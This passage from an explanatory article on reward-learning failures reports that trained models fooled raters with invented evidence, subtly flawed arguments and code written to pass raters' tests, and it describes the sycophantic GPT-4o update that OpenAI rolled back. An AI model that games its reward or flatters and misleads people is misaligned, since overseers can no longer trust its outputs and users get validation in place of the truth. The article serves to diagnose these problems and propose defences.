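| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness hardly changed. A developer measuring only approval would have concluded that training worked. In the first experiment, the raters' final error rate was 58.5 percent, worse than random guessing. The last row, the false-positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't reflect a change in which questions the model failed.

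After training, the models supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and subtly flawed arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and could pass every test the raters wrote. Training reinforced whatever earned the reward, so this behavior doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal state. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance.

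The time limit accounts for part of the effect. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so raters with 3 minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Programming raters had more time and could run the code, but their false-positive rate rose too. The programming reward was also unusually easy to exploit, although its correlation with the raters' judgments (0.59) was close to the raters' correlation with one another (0.63). The models were small even for 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

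Research since then has examined sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the evidence. In Anthropic's early chatbot comparisons, raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing against a reward model sometimes favoured agreement over truth. Some models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 percent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which bias in the comparisons distorts the learned reward and, as a result, changes the policy's behaviour.

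### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A similar failure reached the public on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

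OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

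The update passed most of its tests before release. OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the same kind of feedback contributed to both the reward and the test.

The warning came from expert testers who talked with the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update, choosing the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

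Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

The testers were right in this case, but one case doesn't show that their impressions are generally more reliable than measurements, and OpenAI didn't say how often testers feel that something is off about a harmless update. Still, their impressions didn't come from the same clicks as the reward, so the testers could disagree with it.

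### Breaking the circle

The cheapest precaution is to have the policy judged by held-out raters, people who supplied none of the training judgments. Their ratings can reveal that the policy has exploited errors in the reward model or the tastes of particular contractors. Recruiting these raters from a different population and giving them different instructions makes them less likely to share the original raters' errors.

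Experts with enough time and suitable tools can catch errors that ordinary raters miss. They need access to the sources, and they need to be able to run any software they judge. Their time is expensive, and judging 200 outputs takes 200 hours at an hour each, compared with 10 hours at 3 minutes each. A developer can have experts check a random sample of outputs that ordinary raters have already judged. If the experts reject many that the raters approved, the win rate is not a reliable measure of quality. *RLHS* (2025) proposes giving raters better information by simulating the consequences of the policy's advice before they judge it. For example, a rater might approve of a product recommendation but change their mind after learning that the product lacks a feature they need.

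Tasks whose answers the developer knows but the raters don't can test both the raters and the policy. The developer can mix them in with ordinary tasks and track how often the policy is right, how often raters approve, and how often they accept a wrong answer. If approval rises after training while correctness doesn't, the policy has become more persuasive rather than better. The answers must also be hidden from the policy, or it could learn them in training.

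Some faults in a policy's answers can be checked even when a task has no single correct answer. For example, a developer can describe the same quarrel to the policy twice, once from each person's side, and check whether it supports both people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites research in which models supported whichever side was telling the story. A program or a person can count such contradictions without deciding who was right or which answer is more pleasant to read. A policy that gives both sides the same bad advice would still pass this test.
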